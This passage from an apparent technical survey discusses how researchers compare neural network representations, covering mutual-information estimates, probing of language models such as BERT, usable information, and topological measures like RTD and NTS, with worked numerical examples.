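Researchers have nonetheless published finite values that change during training. The best-known come from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, whose 2017 experiments Geiger reviews. They plotted each layer's estimated mutual information with the input and with the correct label as training went on, a plot called the *information plane*. In a small tanh network, the information about the label rose quickly, and then the information about the input slowly fell. They interpreted the fall as compression, in which the network discards irrelevant detail, and argued that this explained why trained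 networks perform well on new data.

But the network was deterministic, so the true value was either infinite or fixed by the size of the dataset. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had divided each neuron's range into 30 bins and computed the entropy of the binned activations, which depends on how the points are spread out. Suppose a neuron encodes our eight inputs as 0, 1, 2, …, 7. With bins of width 1, each input gets its own bin and the estimate is 3 bits. If we divide every activation by 4, the activations range from 0 to 1.75 and four inputs fall into each of two bins. The estimate drops to 1 bit, even though dividing by 4 is invertible and therefore loses no information.

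Geiger concludes that most of the compression in published information planes is compatible with this kind of geometric change, in which the whole set of points shrinks or the points gather in clusters. Tanh encourages clustering because its outputs pile up near −1 and 1 during training. Saxe and colleagues found compression with tanh but not with ReLU, whose outputs have no upper limit and can spread over more bins as they grow. They also found compression in a badly overfitted network. Geiger judges the evidence against a causal link between compression and good performance to be stronger than the evidence for one.

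Some estimates also violate the data-processing inequality. In a network whose hidden layers had 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 neurons, the estimated information about the input was higher in the fourth layer than in the third throughout training. The fourth layer is computed only from the third, so its true information about the input cannot be higher. The estimate is higher because the fourth layer has more neurons, which gives the inputs more bins to fall into.

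True compression can occur in networks with finitely many activation values. Geiger describes one experiment with activations of −1 or 1 in which information about the input fell while information about the label rose. In another, with neurons that switched on at random, both quantities were calculated exactly and rose throughout training. But binned estimates from ordinary networks depend on the scale, the axes and the bin width, so they lack the independence from coordinates that made mutual information attractive.

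### Making the value finite with noise

Another approach is to add noise, so that nobody can read an activation to unlimited precision. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, describe a method by Goldfeld and colleagues that adds Gaussian noise to every hidden activation. The mutual information with the input is then finite, but it depends on how much noise the researcher adds. If one neuron's activations have a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $s$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then

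$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

For $s=1$, this gives 0.5 bits when $\sigma=1$, 3.3 bits when $\sigma=0.1$ and 6.6 bits when $\sigma=0.01$. The result depends only on the ratio $s/\sigma$, so multiplying the activations by 10 has the same effect as dividing the noise by 10.

If every neuron in a layer receives independent noise of the same size, the noise is the same in every direction. Rotating the layer's activations then leaves the mutual information unchanged, but stretching them can change it. With this noise added, a measure that ignored all bijections now ignores little more than rotations. Saxe and colleagues, who used a similar method, admit that different architectures "may no longer be compared in a common currency of mutual information."

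Using noise the network already has would make the choice less arbitrary. One source is *dropout*, a common training method that randomly switches neurons off. Adilova and colleagues prove that the mutual information is still infinite with dropout, unless the switched-off neurons always cut the layer off from the input, in which case it is zero. With $N$ neurons there are at most $2^N$ on-off patterns, so uncertainty about the pattern can remove at most $N$ bits from an infinite amount, which remains infinite.

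*Gaussian dropout* instead multiplies each activation by a random number centred on 1, which provably makes the value finite under mild conditions. The noise grows in proportion to the activation, so rescaling a neuron no longer changes the value. The relative size of the noise still affects it, and so does rotation, because each neuron receives its own multiplier. Practitioners also normally turn dropout off after training, which makes the network deterministic again.

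Geiger's geometric explanation of compression may not extend to every noisy network. Adilova and colleagues trained several image classifiers with Gaussian dropout, and their estimator showed information about the input falling during training, while binning showed no fall. They suggest that either this compression is not geometric or they had too few samples for binning to work.

### BERT and the original sentence

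Researchers who study language models ran into the same problem with *probes*, classifiers trained to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a network's activations. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that a probe's purpose is to estimate the mutual information between the activations and the property. They apply this to BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. They assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences or positions. The map from sentences to vectors is then invertible, and by the proof above, for any label $T$,

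$$I(T;\text{BERT's vectors}) = I(T;\text{the sentence}).$$

BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the words themselves. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we could use a perfect probe to learn about language but not about BERT. They also recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a less accurate one only gives a worse estimate of the mutual information.

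They tested this in eleven languages against a baseline, fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For parts of speech, they extracted more information from BERT than from fastText in only five languages. For grammatical relations between words, they extracted more from BERT in all eleven, but the gain was at most 12% of the total uncertainty about the label.

The true mutual information cannot be lower for BERT than for fastText, because BERT's vector determines the word and the word determines its fastText vector. Yet in Turkish, the part-of-speech estimate was 0.13 bits lower for BERT. Pimentel and colleagues explain that a probe with limited training data may not find all the information in a vector. The experiment therefore partly measured ease of extraction, and they call for a formal definition of it.

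### Usable information

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) accepts the theorem but rejects the goal of estimating mutual information. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, but a reader without the key cannot use it. Mutual information does not account for the work of decryption or the work a network does to make a property easier to read.

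They use a theory of *usable information*, or V-information, due to Xu and colleagues. The researcher first chooses a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor $q$ takes a representation $R$ and gives a probability to each possible label $T$. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprise of the best predictor in the family:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R) = \inf_{q\in\mathcal V}\, \mathbb E\left[-\log_2 q(T\mid R)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T) = H_{\mathcal V}(T) - H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R).$$

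Here $H_{\mathcal V}(T)$ is the uncertainty when the predictor does not see $R$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every function, usable information equals mutual information.

Suppose the label is the XOR of two random bits, $b_1$ and $b_2$. One network encodes an input as $(b_1,b_2)$, and another encodes it as $(b_1,b_2,\text{XOR})$. Both encodings determine the label, so both contain 1 bit of information about it. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of logistic classifiers, which compute $s$, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and give the label 1 the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

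With the first encoding, the scores for the four inputs must satisfy

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0),$$

because both sides equal $w_1+w_2+2c$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights and $c$ is the constant. The label is 0 for the two inputs on the left and 1 for the two on the right, so the classifier needs low scores on the left and high scores on the right. But both pairs have the same average score, $m$. The surprise is a convex function of the score, so its average over the four inputs is at least

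$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+e^{m}) + \tfrac12\log_2(1+e^{-m}) \;\ge\; 1.$$

Setting every weight to zero gives a surprise of exactly 1 bit, the same as guessing. The classifier therefore extracts 0 bits.

With the second encoding, it can put a weight $w$ on the third neuron and zero on the others, and set the constant to $-w/2$. Its average surprise is then $\log_2(1+e^{-w/2})$, which approaches zero as $w$ grows, so the usable information is 1 bit.

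| Encoding | Mutual information with the label | Usable by a logistic classifier |
|---|---|---|
| $(b_1, b_2)$ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| $(b_1, b_2, \text{XOR})$ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

An invertible map takes one encoding to the other, so a measure invariant to all invertible maps gives both the same value. Usable information can distinguish them only because it is not invariant to that map. It is invariant to an invertible map if composing any predictor in $\mathcal V$ with the map or its inverse gives another predictor in $\mathcal V$. For logistic classifiers, this holds for invertible affine maps, and CCA is invariant to the same maps.

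A larger family of probes moves the measure back towards mutual information. Two ReLU neurons can compute the XOR as $\text{ReLU}(b_1+b_2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(b_1+b_2-1)$, so a probe with one small hidden layer extracts 1 bit from both encodings. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property, and deliberately do not name a correct one. As with linear maps between wide layers, even a linear probe can fit any labels if there are too few examples, so researchers must test the probe on new data.

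### Conditioning on a baseline

Researchers often subtract a baseline's score from a representation's score, which can hide what the representation adds. Suppose the label is the pair $(b_1,b_2)$, the baseline contains only $b_1$ and the representation contains only $b_2$. Each gives 1 bit about the label, so the difference is zero. Hewitt and colleagues propose *conditional probing*, which trains one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and representation together. Here the second probe extracts 2 bits and the first extracts 1, so the representation adds 1 bit.

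They applied both methods with linear probes to ELMo, a language model with two contextual layers, using its context-free word vectors as the baseline. Subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Conditioning halved the apparent loss between the layers, from 0.04 bits to 0.02. RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, showed the same pattern for parts of speech, but conditioning made no difference for sentiment or named entities.

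Mutual information cannot distinguish between injective representations, even when conditioned on a baseline, because each adds exactly as much information to the baseline as the whole sentence would. Conditional probing can compare layers because it also limits the probe.

### Limiting the data instead

A probe that could eventually learn any function can still be informative if it has few examples to learn from. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure how much a representation helps a Bayesian learner, which starts with prior beliefs and updates them on a dataset $d_N$ of $N$ labelled examples. Their *Bayesian mutual information* is

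$$I_\theta(R\to T\mid d_N) = H_\theta(T\mid d_N) - H_\theta(T\mid R, d_N),$$

where each term is the learner's average surprise at labels drawn from the true distribution.

Unlike mutual information, this quantity can be negative. Suppose $R$ and $T$ are independent coin flips, but the learner starts out believing that they match with probability 2/3. Its average surprise at $T$ is 1 bit without seeing $R$ and $\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac32 + \tfrac12\log_2 3 \approx 1.085$ bits after seeing it, so $R$ gives the learner about $-0.085$ bits of information about $T$. The data-processing inequality also fails, so a network can make its input more informative to such a learner.

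Pimentel and Cotterell plotted this quantity against the number of training examples. In English, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, made more information available than BERT or RoBERTa. With very few examples, all three gave negative values for grammatical relations, because the probe overfitted their high-dimensional vectors, while fastText gave a positive value. For parts of speech, random word vectors started far below fastText and slowly caught up, even though both identify the word and so have the same true mutual information with the label.

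With unlimited data, Bayesian mutual information converges to ordinary mutual information if the learner's models include the true distribution, and otherwise to usable information. With limited data, its value also depends on the prior. Pimentel and Cotterell's prior favours probes with weights near zero. If all the activations were shrunk a thousandfold, the probe would need weights a thousand times larger, which this prior makes unlikely. The prior therefore sets a scale for the activations, much as added noise does.

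### From labels back to layers

Probes measure information about a label, but the target can also be another network's activations. Almudévar and Ortega base their comparison of representations on usable information.

The simplest version is ordinary linear regression. Suppose the predictors in $\mathcal V$ are Gaussian distributions with fixed variance $\sigma^2$, whose mean is a linear function of the first layer plus a constant. The usable information about the second layer is then proportional to the variance that the regression explains. Dividing the explained variance by the total variance gives $R^2$, one of the similarity scores that Kornblith and colleagues examine.

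This score treats the two layers differently. Any invertible linear map of the predicting layer leaves it unchanged, but stretching the target can change it. Suppose the predicting layer has one neuron, $b_1$, and the target has two, $b_1$ and $b_2$, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The regression explains half of the target's variance. If we multiply the target's first neuron by 3, the regression explains 90%, although neither layer has gained or lost any information. Predicting the one-neuron layer from the two-neuron layer explains 100% in both cases.

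## The view that topology is the right level of comparison

A measure of usable information depends on which predictors the researcher allows, whereas a topological comparison uses none. Researchers instead compare which inputs each network places near each other and how those neighbourhoods join into clusters and loops, with less weight on exact distances.

Lin and Kriegeskorte argue for comparing topology because they expect large distances to vary between people and between random seeds. They also give a geometric reason to expect this variation. If clusters of activation vectors lie at random places in a high-dimensional space, a linear classifier can usually separate any group of clusters from the rest, so later stages can work with almost any arrangement. They compare this to a storage room, where putting related things together largely fixes where each one goes, but there are many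 ways to keep unrelated things apart. Very small distances are also unreliable, because measurement noise easily changes them.

### Topological representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists often compare two systems with *representational similarity analysis* (RSA). They show both systems the same $n$ stimuli, compute the distance between every pair of responses within each system, and compare the two $n \times n$ distance matrices. Lin and Kriegeskorte's *topological RSA* adds a step that removes the differences among small distances and among large ones.

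They first replace each distance with its rank in its own matrix, written as a fraction between 0 and 1. They then choose a lower threshold $l$ and an upper threshold $u$, and transform each ranked distance $d$:

$$GT_{l,u}(d) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d \le l,\\[2pt] \dfrac{d-l}{u-l} & \text{if } l < d < u,\\[2pt] 1 & \text{if } d \ge u.\end{cases}$$

With $l = 0.40$ and $u = 0.65$, for example, a pair at the 30th percentile gets 0, a pair at the 50th gets 0.4 and a pair at the 80th gets 1. The last step is to compare the two transformed matrices entry by entry, using Euclidean distance.

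Setting $l$ to zero and $u$ to the maximum gives ordinary RSA on ranks. As $l$ and $u$ approach each other, almost every entry becomes 0 or 1, so the matrix records little more than which pairs count as neighbours. A second version of the method links every pair closer than $u$ and measures the shortest route between two stimuli along the links.

They illustrate the method with 40 stimuli along a figure eight. In one shape the strands cross in the middle, and in another they pass close by without touching. Each shape also has a bent copy. Ordinary distance matrices mostly separated the flat shapes from the bent ones, whereas the shortest-route matrices separated the crossed shapes from the uncrossed ones, because a crossing gives many pairs of stimuli a shortcut. The crossed and uncrossed shapes also differ in their fibres, since two different inputs share an activation vector where the strands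 cross.

### Identifying brain regions and network layers

Lin and Kriegeskorte tested whether this helps to recognise the same brain region in different people. They used functional MRI recordings of eight visual regions in 24 people, who each viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places. They left out one person at a time, averaged the other people's matrices for each region, and assigned each of the left-out person's regions to the closest average. To compare kinds of threshold, they sampled ten pairs of $l$ and $u$ from each of five zones, including a "topology-sensitive" zone with $l$ close to $u$ and a "geometry-sensitive" zone near ordinary RSA.

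The topology-sensitive and geometry-sensitive zones did not differ significantly ($p = 0.434$). Both did significantly better than a zone with two low thresholds, where only very close neighbours counted ($p \approx 0.005$ each). The best single setting was $l = 0.40$ and $u = 0.65$, though others came close.

This result gives limited support to the idea that neighbours are what people share. At the best setting, the transform gives zero distance to 40% of all pairs, so the average image has about 24 "neighbours" among the other 61. A quarter of the pairs also keep graded distances. A coarse division into near and far thus identified a region, while the settings closest to the everyday meaning of "neighbour" did worst.

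For networks, they trained ten copies of a nine-layer convolutional image classifier from different random seeds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then identified layers in a left-out copy in the same way, adding increasing Gaussian noise to the distances. With little noise, the two zones again performed similarly. Once the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.2, the geometry-sensitive settings did better, contrary to the hope that topology would be more robust to noise. Compressing distances removes some noise, but also signal that could have averaged the noise out.

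Lin and Kriegeskorte accept that topological RSA only matched ordinary RSA, and they don't recommend replacing geometric measures in general. They point out that it used much less information, which suggests that differences among the smallest distances, and among the largest, add little to identifying a region. They also think that topology needs its own test when a theory predicts how responses connect but not how far apart they are. For example, a theory might predict that responses to lines at every orientation form a closed loop, which is compatible with infinitely many distance matrices.

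### Shared neighbours in vision and language models

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that networks share neighbours. The hypothesis holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. The paper compares 12 language models with 17 vision models, 204 pairs in all, on 1,024 images paired with text.

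They used two scores that ignore the sizes of distances. The first finds each input's ten nearest neighbours in each model and takes the proportion that the models share. The second uses the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points. A tree on $n$ points has $n-1$ links, and the score is the proportion that appear in both models' trees. To allow for chance, they shuffled the pairing of images and text 500 times and recomputed each score. Both scores were significantly above chance for all 204 pairs of models, and they were generally higher for larger models.

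They then gave a shared link less weight if its length differed between the two models. If $r$ is the ratio of the two lengths after scaling, the link counts for $e^{-|\log r|/\tau}$ instead of 1. With $\tau = 0.1$, links that differ in length by 10% count for about 0.39, and the scores fell to 39.2% of their original value for neighbours and 34.9% for trees. With $\tau = 0.01$, a 1% difference reduces a link's weight by a similar amount, and the scores fell to 5.8% and 5.5%.

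The fall is partly built into the formula, as You and colleagues acknowledge, since a smaller $\tau$ can only reduce the score. More informatively, they found that the advantage of larger models also shrank as the required agreement on length became closer. Larger models therefore seem to agree more on which images or texts are related, but not much more on how far apart they are.

You et al. also conclude that the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods, because the minimum spanning tree connects all the points. The two scores correlate at 0.968 across the 204 pairs. But if all distances differ, the tree always includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. One link can join at most two points to their nearest neighbours, so at least half of the tree consists of nearest-neighbour links. The two scores would therefore tend to agree even if the models shared only local structure.

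### Persistent homology

Choosing one distance threshold for "near" is somewhat arbitrary, so *persistent homology* uses all of them. We start with separate points and raise the threshold from zero. When two points are within that distance of each other, we join them with a line. When three points are all joined, we fill in the triangle, and we do the same for larger groups. As the threshold rises, clusters merge, and loops and enclosed voids appear and later close up. Each feature has a bar that runs from the threshold where it appears to the threshold where it disappears, and the full set of bars is the *barcode*.

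For example, the four corners of a square with sides of length 1 form four clusters at threshold 0. At threshold 1 the four sides appear at once, which merges the clusters into one and creates a loop. At $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ the diagonals appear, the triangles fill in and the loop disappears. The barcode has three bars from 0 to 1 for the clusters that merge, one endless bar for the cluster that remains, and a bar from 1 to 1.41 for the loop.

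If we stretch the square into a rectangle with sides of 1 and 2, two of the merges still happen at 1, but the third happens at 2. The loop now lasts from 2 to $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. If we move the points onto a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3, no loop appears at any threshold. A diffeomorphism of the plane can move the four corners of the square to either arrangement, so the barcode of a sample is not invariant to diffeomorphisms.

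Two measures compare such summaries without needing to match up the points, so they can compare networks that received different inputs. *Geometry Score*, which Khrulkov and Oseledets proposed in 2018 for comparing image generators, summarises how long loops persist in each set of points. *IMD*, by Tsitsulin and colleagues, compares how heat would spread over a graph that links nearby points. Wang and Hu (2026) object in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* that these measures discard valuable information when the inputs are paired.

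Suppose one network places inputs 1 and 2 in one cluster and inputs 3 and 4 in another, with a distance of 1 within each cluster and 10 between clusters. A second network has the same distances within and between clusters but groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The two barcodes are identical, even though the networks group the inputs differently.

### Representation Topology Divergence

*Representation Topology Divergence* (Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces RTD, a measure that compares two equal-sized sets of points using a known one-to-one pairing between them. The two sets may lie in spaces of different dimension.

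Let $w_{ij}$ be the distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ in the first network and $v_{ij}$ the distance in the second. Researchers usually divide each matrix by its own 90th percentile to put the two on a similar scale. They then take the smaller of the two distances for every pair:

$$m_{ij} = \min(w_{ij}, v_{ij}).$$

At any threshold, the graph for $m$ joins two inputs if at least one of the networks places them within that threshold. If both networks have the same clusters and loops at the same scales, combining them changes nothing. If the second network joins two groups that the first keeps apart, the groups merge at a lower threshold in $m$ than in $w$. RTD records the interval between those two thresholds as a bar, does the same for loops and other features, and adds up the lengths of the bars.

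The total depends on which network comes first, so the usual score averages the totals from both orders. Klabunde and colleagues report that the recommended procedure also averages over ten random subsets of 500 inputs.

*Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), a survey, describes experiments with two convolutional image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-20. The RTD between each network's current and final activations fell during training. This is a weak test because a network late in training has nearly the same weights as the final network, so almost any sensible measure would show a fall. The survey also reports that RTD between trained networks correlated well with how often their predictions disagreed. This is better evidence that RTD detects differences that matter, though the survey calls for more experiments.

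### RTD-lite and two worked examples

Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025), in *RTD-Lite*, simplified the calculation by keeping clusters and dropping loops and voids. We can build a minimum spanning tree by going through the pairs from closest to furthest and keeping a link only if it joins two groups that are still separate. The lengths of the tree's links are therefore exactly the distances at which clusters merge. If $\text{MST}(w)$ is the total length of the tree for $w$, the total delay is

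$$\text{RTD-lite}(w,v) = \text{MST}(w) - \text{MST}(\min(w,v)).$$

In the example with four inputs, the first network's tree has two links of length 1 and one of length 10, so its total is 12. In the combined matrix, the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 1–3 and 2–4 all have distance 1, so three links of length 1 connect all four inputs. RTD-lite is $12 - 3 = 9$, and by symmetry the other direction also gives 9. The 9 is the length of a single bar, which runs from 1, where the first network's two clusters merge in the combined graph, to 10, where they merge in the first network.

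If we reduce the distance across clusters from 10 to 2 in both networks, the tree's total becomes 4 and RTD-lite falls to 1, even though the networks' groupings differ exactly as before. Dividing every distance by the largest one reduces this effect, giving 0.9 when the distance across clusters is 10 and 0.5 when it is 2. Dividing by the 90th percentile gives the same values, because it equals the largest distance in this example.

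Scaling can change which direction of RTD-lite is nonzero. Suppose the first network places all four inputs at distance 1 from each other, while the second places them in two clusters, with distance 1 within clusters and 10 between them. Without scaling, $\text{RTD-lite}(w,v)$ is 0 and $\text{RTD-lite}(v,w)$ is 9. Dividing each matrix by its largest distance shrinks the second network's within-cluster distances to 0.1, and the two values become 1.8 and 0.

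RTD-lite can also be zero for representations that differ. Suppose one network places three inputs on a line in the order 1, 2, 3, one unit apart, and another places them in the order 1, 3, 2 with the same spacing. The trees for $w$ and $v$ both have length 2. All three distances in the combined matrix are 1, so its tree also has length 2. RTD-lite is therefore zero in both directions, even though input 2 is in the middle in only one network. Including loops would not detect the difference, because three points form a filled triangle as soon as all its sides appear. A zero here means only that combining the networks merges no clusters early, although Klabunde and colleagues take an RTD of zero to mean that two representations are equivalent.

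### A symmetric version

Wang and Hu proposed comparing the combined matrix with another one, which takes the larger of the two distances for each pair. At a given threshold, its graph joins two inputs only if both networks place them within that threshold. The simplified form of their *Symmetric Representation Topology Divergence* is

$$\text{SRTD-lite} = \text{MST}(\max(w,v)) - \text{MST}(\min(w,v)).$$

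This doesn't depend on the order of the networks, and it detects the difference on the line. The larger distances between the three inputs are 2, 1 and 2, so the first tree has length 3 and SRTD-lite is 1. For the four inputs in clusters 10 apart, every larger distance is 10, so SRTD-lite is $30 - 3 = 27$.

They also define $\text{Max-RTD-lite}(w,v)$ as $\text{MST}(\max(w,v)) - \text{MST}(w)$. Adding this to $\text{RTD-lite}(w,v)$ gives SRTD-lite, because the two $\text{MST}(w)$ terms cancel. None of the three can be negative, so SRTD-lite is at least as large as either of the others. But Wang and Hu state that SRTD-lite always lies between the other two, with Max-RTD-lite the largest. Under the definitions in their proof, which average the two directions, this is false whenever RTD-lite is above zero. In the cluster example, RTD-lite is 9, Max-RTD-lite is 18 and SRTD-lite is 27. The stated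 order holds if we add the two directions instead of averaging them, which gives 18 for RTD-lite, 27 for SRTD-lite and 36 for Max-RTD-lite.

### Normalized Topological Similarity

All these scores are sums with no upper limit, so a score of 27 is hard to interpret. Wang and Hu therefore also proposed *Normalized Topological Similarity* (NTS), which lies between −1 and 1. They build a minimum spanning tree for each network and collect every pair of inputs linked in at least one tree. They then rank those pairs within each network and correlate the two sets of ranks.

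NTS-E ranks the pairs by distance. NTS-M ranks them by the threshold at which the two inputs first belong to the same cluster. For example, inputs 1, 2 and 3 might lie at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line in one network, and at 0, −1 and 2 in the other. In both networks, inputs 1 and 2 merge at a threshold of 1 and input 3 joins them at 2, so NTS-M is 1. But input 3 is closer to input 2 in the first network and closer to input 1 in the second, so NTS-E is 0.5.

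Wang and Hu tested these scores on ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. They compared layers across all 45 pairs of networks, using 5,000 test images. With both NTS and CKA, similarity between layers fell steadily as the difference in depth grew. With SRTD-lite, the pattern was less regular, and the first layer could be closer to the last layer than a middle layer was. NTS and SRTD-lite also changed sharply at the final pooling layer, but CKA did not.

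Pooling averages over the whole image, so it could plausibly change the representation a lot. But the experiment doesn't establish how large the change should be, so it doesn't show that the small change measured by CKA was wrong. The drop in NTS also doesn't show that pooling changed the representation's topology in the mathematical sense, because a change in the order of distances is enough to lower NTS.

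They also compared 17 language models on 1,000 questions and answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, using the last token's vector in the sixth layer. Most pairs that did not involve a Llama model had CKA scores above 0.8, so CKA hardly separated the model families. NTS scores were more spread out. The comparison between a DeepSeek model and the Qwen family it derives from also had a high NTS-E score but a surprisingly low CKA score.

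This is evidence that NTS can recover a known relationship that CKA misses, but Wang and Hu made choices that may have favoured NTS. They picked the sixth layer because it separated the models best. They also standardised the activations before computing NTS. Without this step, they found the scores unexpectedly low, especially for Llama models. If standardising means giving each neuron the same variance, it makes the result depend on the neuron axes. Rotating the activations mixes neurons with large and small variances, so standardising afterwards gives different distances.

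### Why these scores do not become vacuous

In the cluster example, the two networks group four inputs differently. Michor and Vizman's theorem implies that some diffeomorphism of the activation space maps each input's vector in the first network to its vector in the second. A measure invariant to homeomorphisms would therefore give a perfect match, but RTD-lite is 9. RTD-lite avoids the vacuous result because it depends on distances, which a diffeomorphism can change.

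The same is true of every paired score in this family. Topological RSA and NTS use only the order of distances, but a homeomorphism can change that order too. The table below gives the values for the worked examples after dividing by the largest distance, with ties in NTS-E broken in favour of the lowest-numbered inputs. All the scores ignore rotations, reflections and shifts.

| Comparison | What else it ignores | Clusters 10 apart | Clusters 2 apart | Three inputs on a line |
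|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTD-lite | Uniform scaling | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| SRTD-lite | Uniform scaling | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| NTS-E | Any change that keeps distances in the same order | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Barcodes without pairing | Which input is which | Identical | Identical | Identical |
| Any homeomorphism of a large enough space | All continuous, invertible distortion | Match | Match | Match |

Topological RSA on ranks ignores the same changes as NTS-E, and so do the two unweighted scores from You and colleagues. These rank-based scores are the more permissive ones. They ignore any change that keeps distances in the same order, but that condition is much stricter than it may sound. Stretching one axis of the activation space usually changes the order of some distances, so these scores are not invariant even to all linear maps. Unrolling a Swiss roll also changes the order, because points on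 neighbouring turns of the spiral stop being close.

Wang and Hu's experiment with *autoencoders*, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, shows how closely these scores depend on geometry. They trained the networks to compress images to 16 numbers, with and without a penalty for a high SRTD between the images and their codes. The penalty raised the correlation between distances among the images and distances among their codes from 0.857 to 0.948 on photographs of 20 objects, and from 0.874 to 0.957 on pictures of clothing. A penalty that depended only on topology would not have rewarded the networks for preserving distances.

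These scores are therefore topological only in a qualified sense. A finite set of points has no clusters or loops until we join the points that lie within some threshold distance of each other. The features we can count at each threshold are strictly topological, but the barcode also records the distances at which they occur. It would be more accurate to say that the scores compare connectivity at different distances.

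### When strict topology is informative

Persistent homology can also estimate a shape's topology from sampled points. If we sample a smooth shape densely enough, its real loops last over a long range of thresholds, while accidental loops between neighbouring points disappear quickly. Counting only the loops that last then gives the number of loops in the underlying shape, which is a true topological invariant.

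That number is useful when we don't know which inputs to one system correspond to which inputs to the other. Lin and Kriegeskorte describe recordings from *grid cells*, neurons involved in navigation, whose combined activity forms a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut. Another study found that activity in the primary visual cortex forms a sphere, with dimensions that may correspond to the orientation and fineness of a pattern. A torus has two independent loops that cannot shrink to a point, while a sphere has none, so no homeomorphism relates them. Researchers can establish this difference even if the recordings come from different animals and share no stimuli.

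A match is less informative. A circle of head directions in one animal and a circle of colours in another have the same topology but represent different things. Lin and Kriegeskorte also give an example in which topology doesn't capture the interesting feature. Many visual systems represent horizontal and vertical lines more precisely than slanted ones, but the responses still form a circle, and the extra precision appears only in the distances between responses.

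When inputs are paired, strict topology can distinguish two representations only if at least one of them merges inputs or tears the input space. Continuous, injective encodings of a compact input space are all homeomorphic to it. If a loop disappears between two continuous layers, the later layer must have merged some inputs.

Suppose the inputs form the circle $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and a layer keeps the first coordinate but replaces the second with its absolute value. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since $|s| = \text{ReLU}(s) + \text{ReLU}(-s)$. The layer folds the circle onto its upper half, merging each angle $\theta$ with $-\theta$, so the loop disappears.

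But merging does not always change the topology. If we apply ReLU to each coordinate of the same circle, every angle between 180° and 270° maps to $(0,0)$. The rest of the circle becomes two straight edges and a quarter-circle, which form a closed loop. A quarter of the inputs now share one activation vector, but the number of loops is still one. Comparing fibres would detect this merger.

Ordinary layers are continuous, so they cannot tear a connected set of inputs. A layer that sends each input to the highest-scoring sub-network can, because a tiny change to an input near the boundary between two sub-networks may move its output to a distant vector. A continuous layer can also appear to tear the set by stretching part of it until the samples there are sparse, and a barcode computed from a finite sample may not distinguish this from a real tear.

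This makes reports of topology changing across layers hard to interpret. *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures* (2024) cites a finding by Wheeler and colleagues that better-trained networks tend to have more topologically complex representations. *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) tests whether topology becomes simpler with depth in networks whose layers learn to predict each other's activity. Because such networks can approximately reconstruct their inputs, it also tests whether the need to reconstruct limits how far the topology can simplify. It is sensible to expect such a limit, because a layer that merges inputs cannot reconstruct them exactly. But a layer can also remove a loop from its barcode without merging inputs, by squeezing the loop below the spacing of the samples, and an inverse then still exists.

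### Sample size, unusual pairs and cost

The sum of bar lengths tends to grow with the number of inputs, because a minimum spanning tree on $n$ points has $n-1$ links. Scores computed on 500 images are therefore not comparable with scores computed on 5,000. Using the same number of inputs each time solves this, as does using a bounded score such as NTS.

Neither solution helps if the sample is too sparse to reveal the shape. Covering a line of length 1 at intervals of 0.1 takes about ten points, but covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 at the same spacing takes about ten billion. Photographs vary in many ways at once, so a sample of a few thousand may reveal clusters while missing most loops and voids. Lin and Kriegeskorte had no simple topological hypothesis for their visual data because the space of visual representations has many dimensions. The approach is more reliable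 when inputs vary in one or two known ways, such as in head direction.

The result also depends on which inputs are chosen. Suppose two clusters are 10 apart and we add nine inputs between them, spaced 1 apart in a line. The clusters now merge at a distance of 1 instead of 10, although none of the original vectors has moved. Lin and Kriegeskorte warn that shortest-route distances are sensitive in the same way, because the route between two stimuli depends on which others are present. Ranking the distances, as NTS does, doesn't prevent this, because the extra inputs change the tree.

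A few unusual pairs can also dominate a sum of bars. When Wang and Hu compared language-model responses to StereoSet, a benchmark for social bias, they found a case in which one bar accounted for most of the total, and they gave this as a reason to prefer ranks. Their TruthfulQA results suggest that there are other problems too. SRTD-lite was 80 between the DeepSeek model and its Qwen parent, but 47 between two unrelated models, InternLM2.5 and Mistral. The three longest bars for DeepSeek and Qwen add up to about 1.8, roughly 2% of the total, so removing them would still leave the related pair looking much less similar than the unrelated one.

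Long bars can help with diagnosis because each one can be traced to particular inputs. The longest bar between DeepSeek and Qwen came from two questions with the same answer, one about which relatives a person may not marry in Canada and the other about the same rule in the UK. A researcher can ask why the models treat such a pair differently, which is harder to do with a single CKA score.

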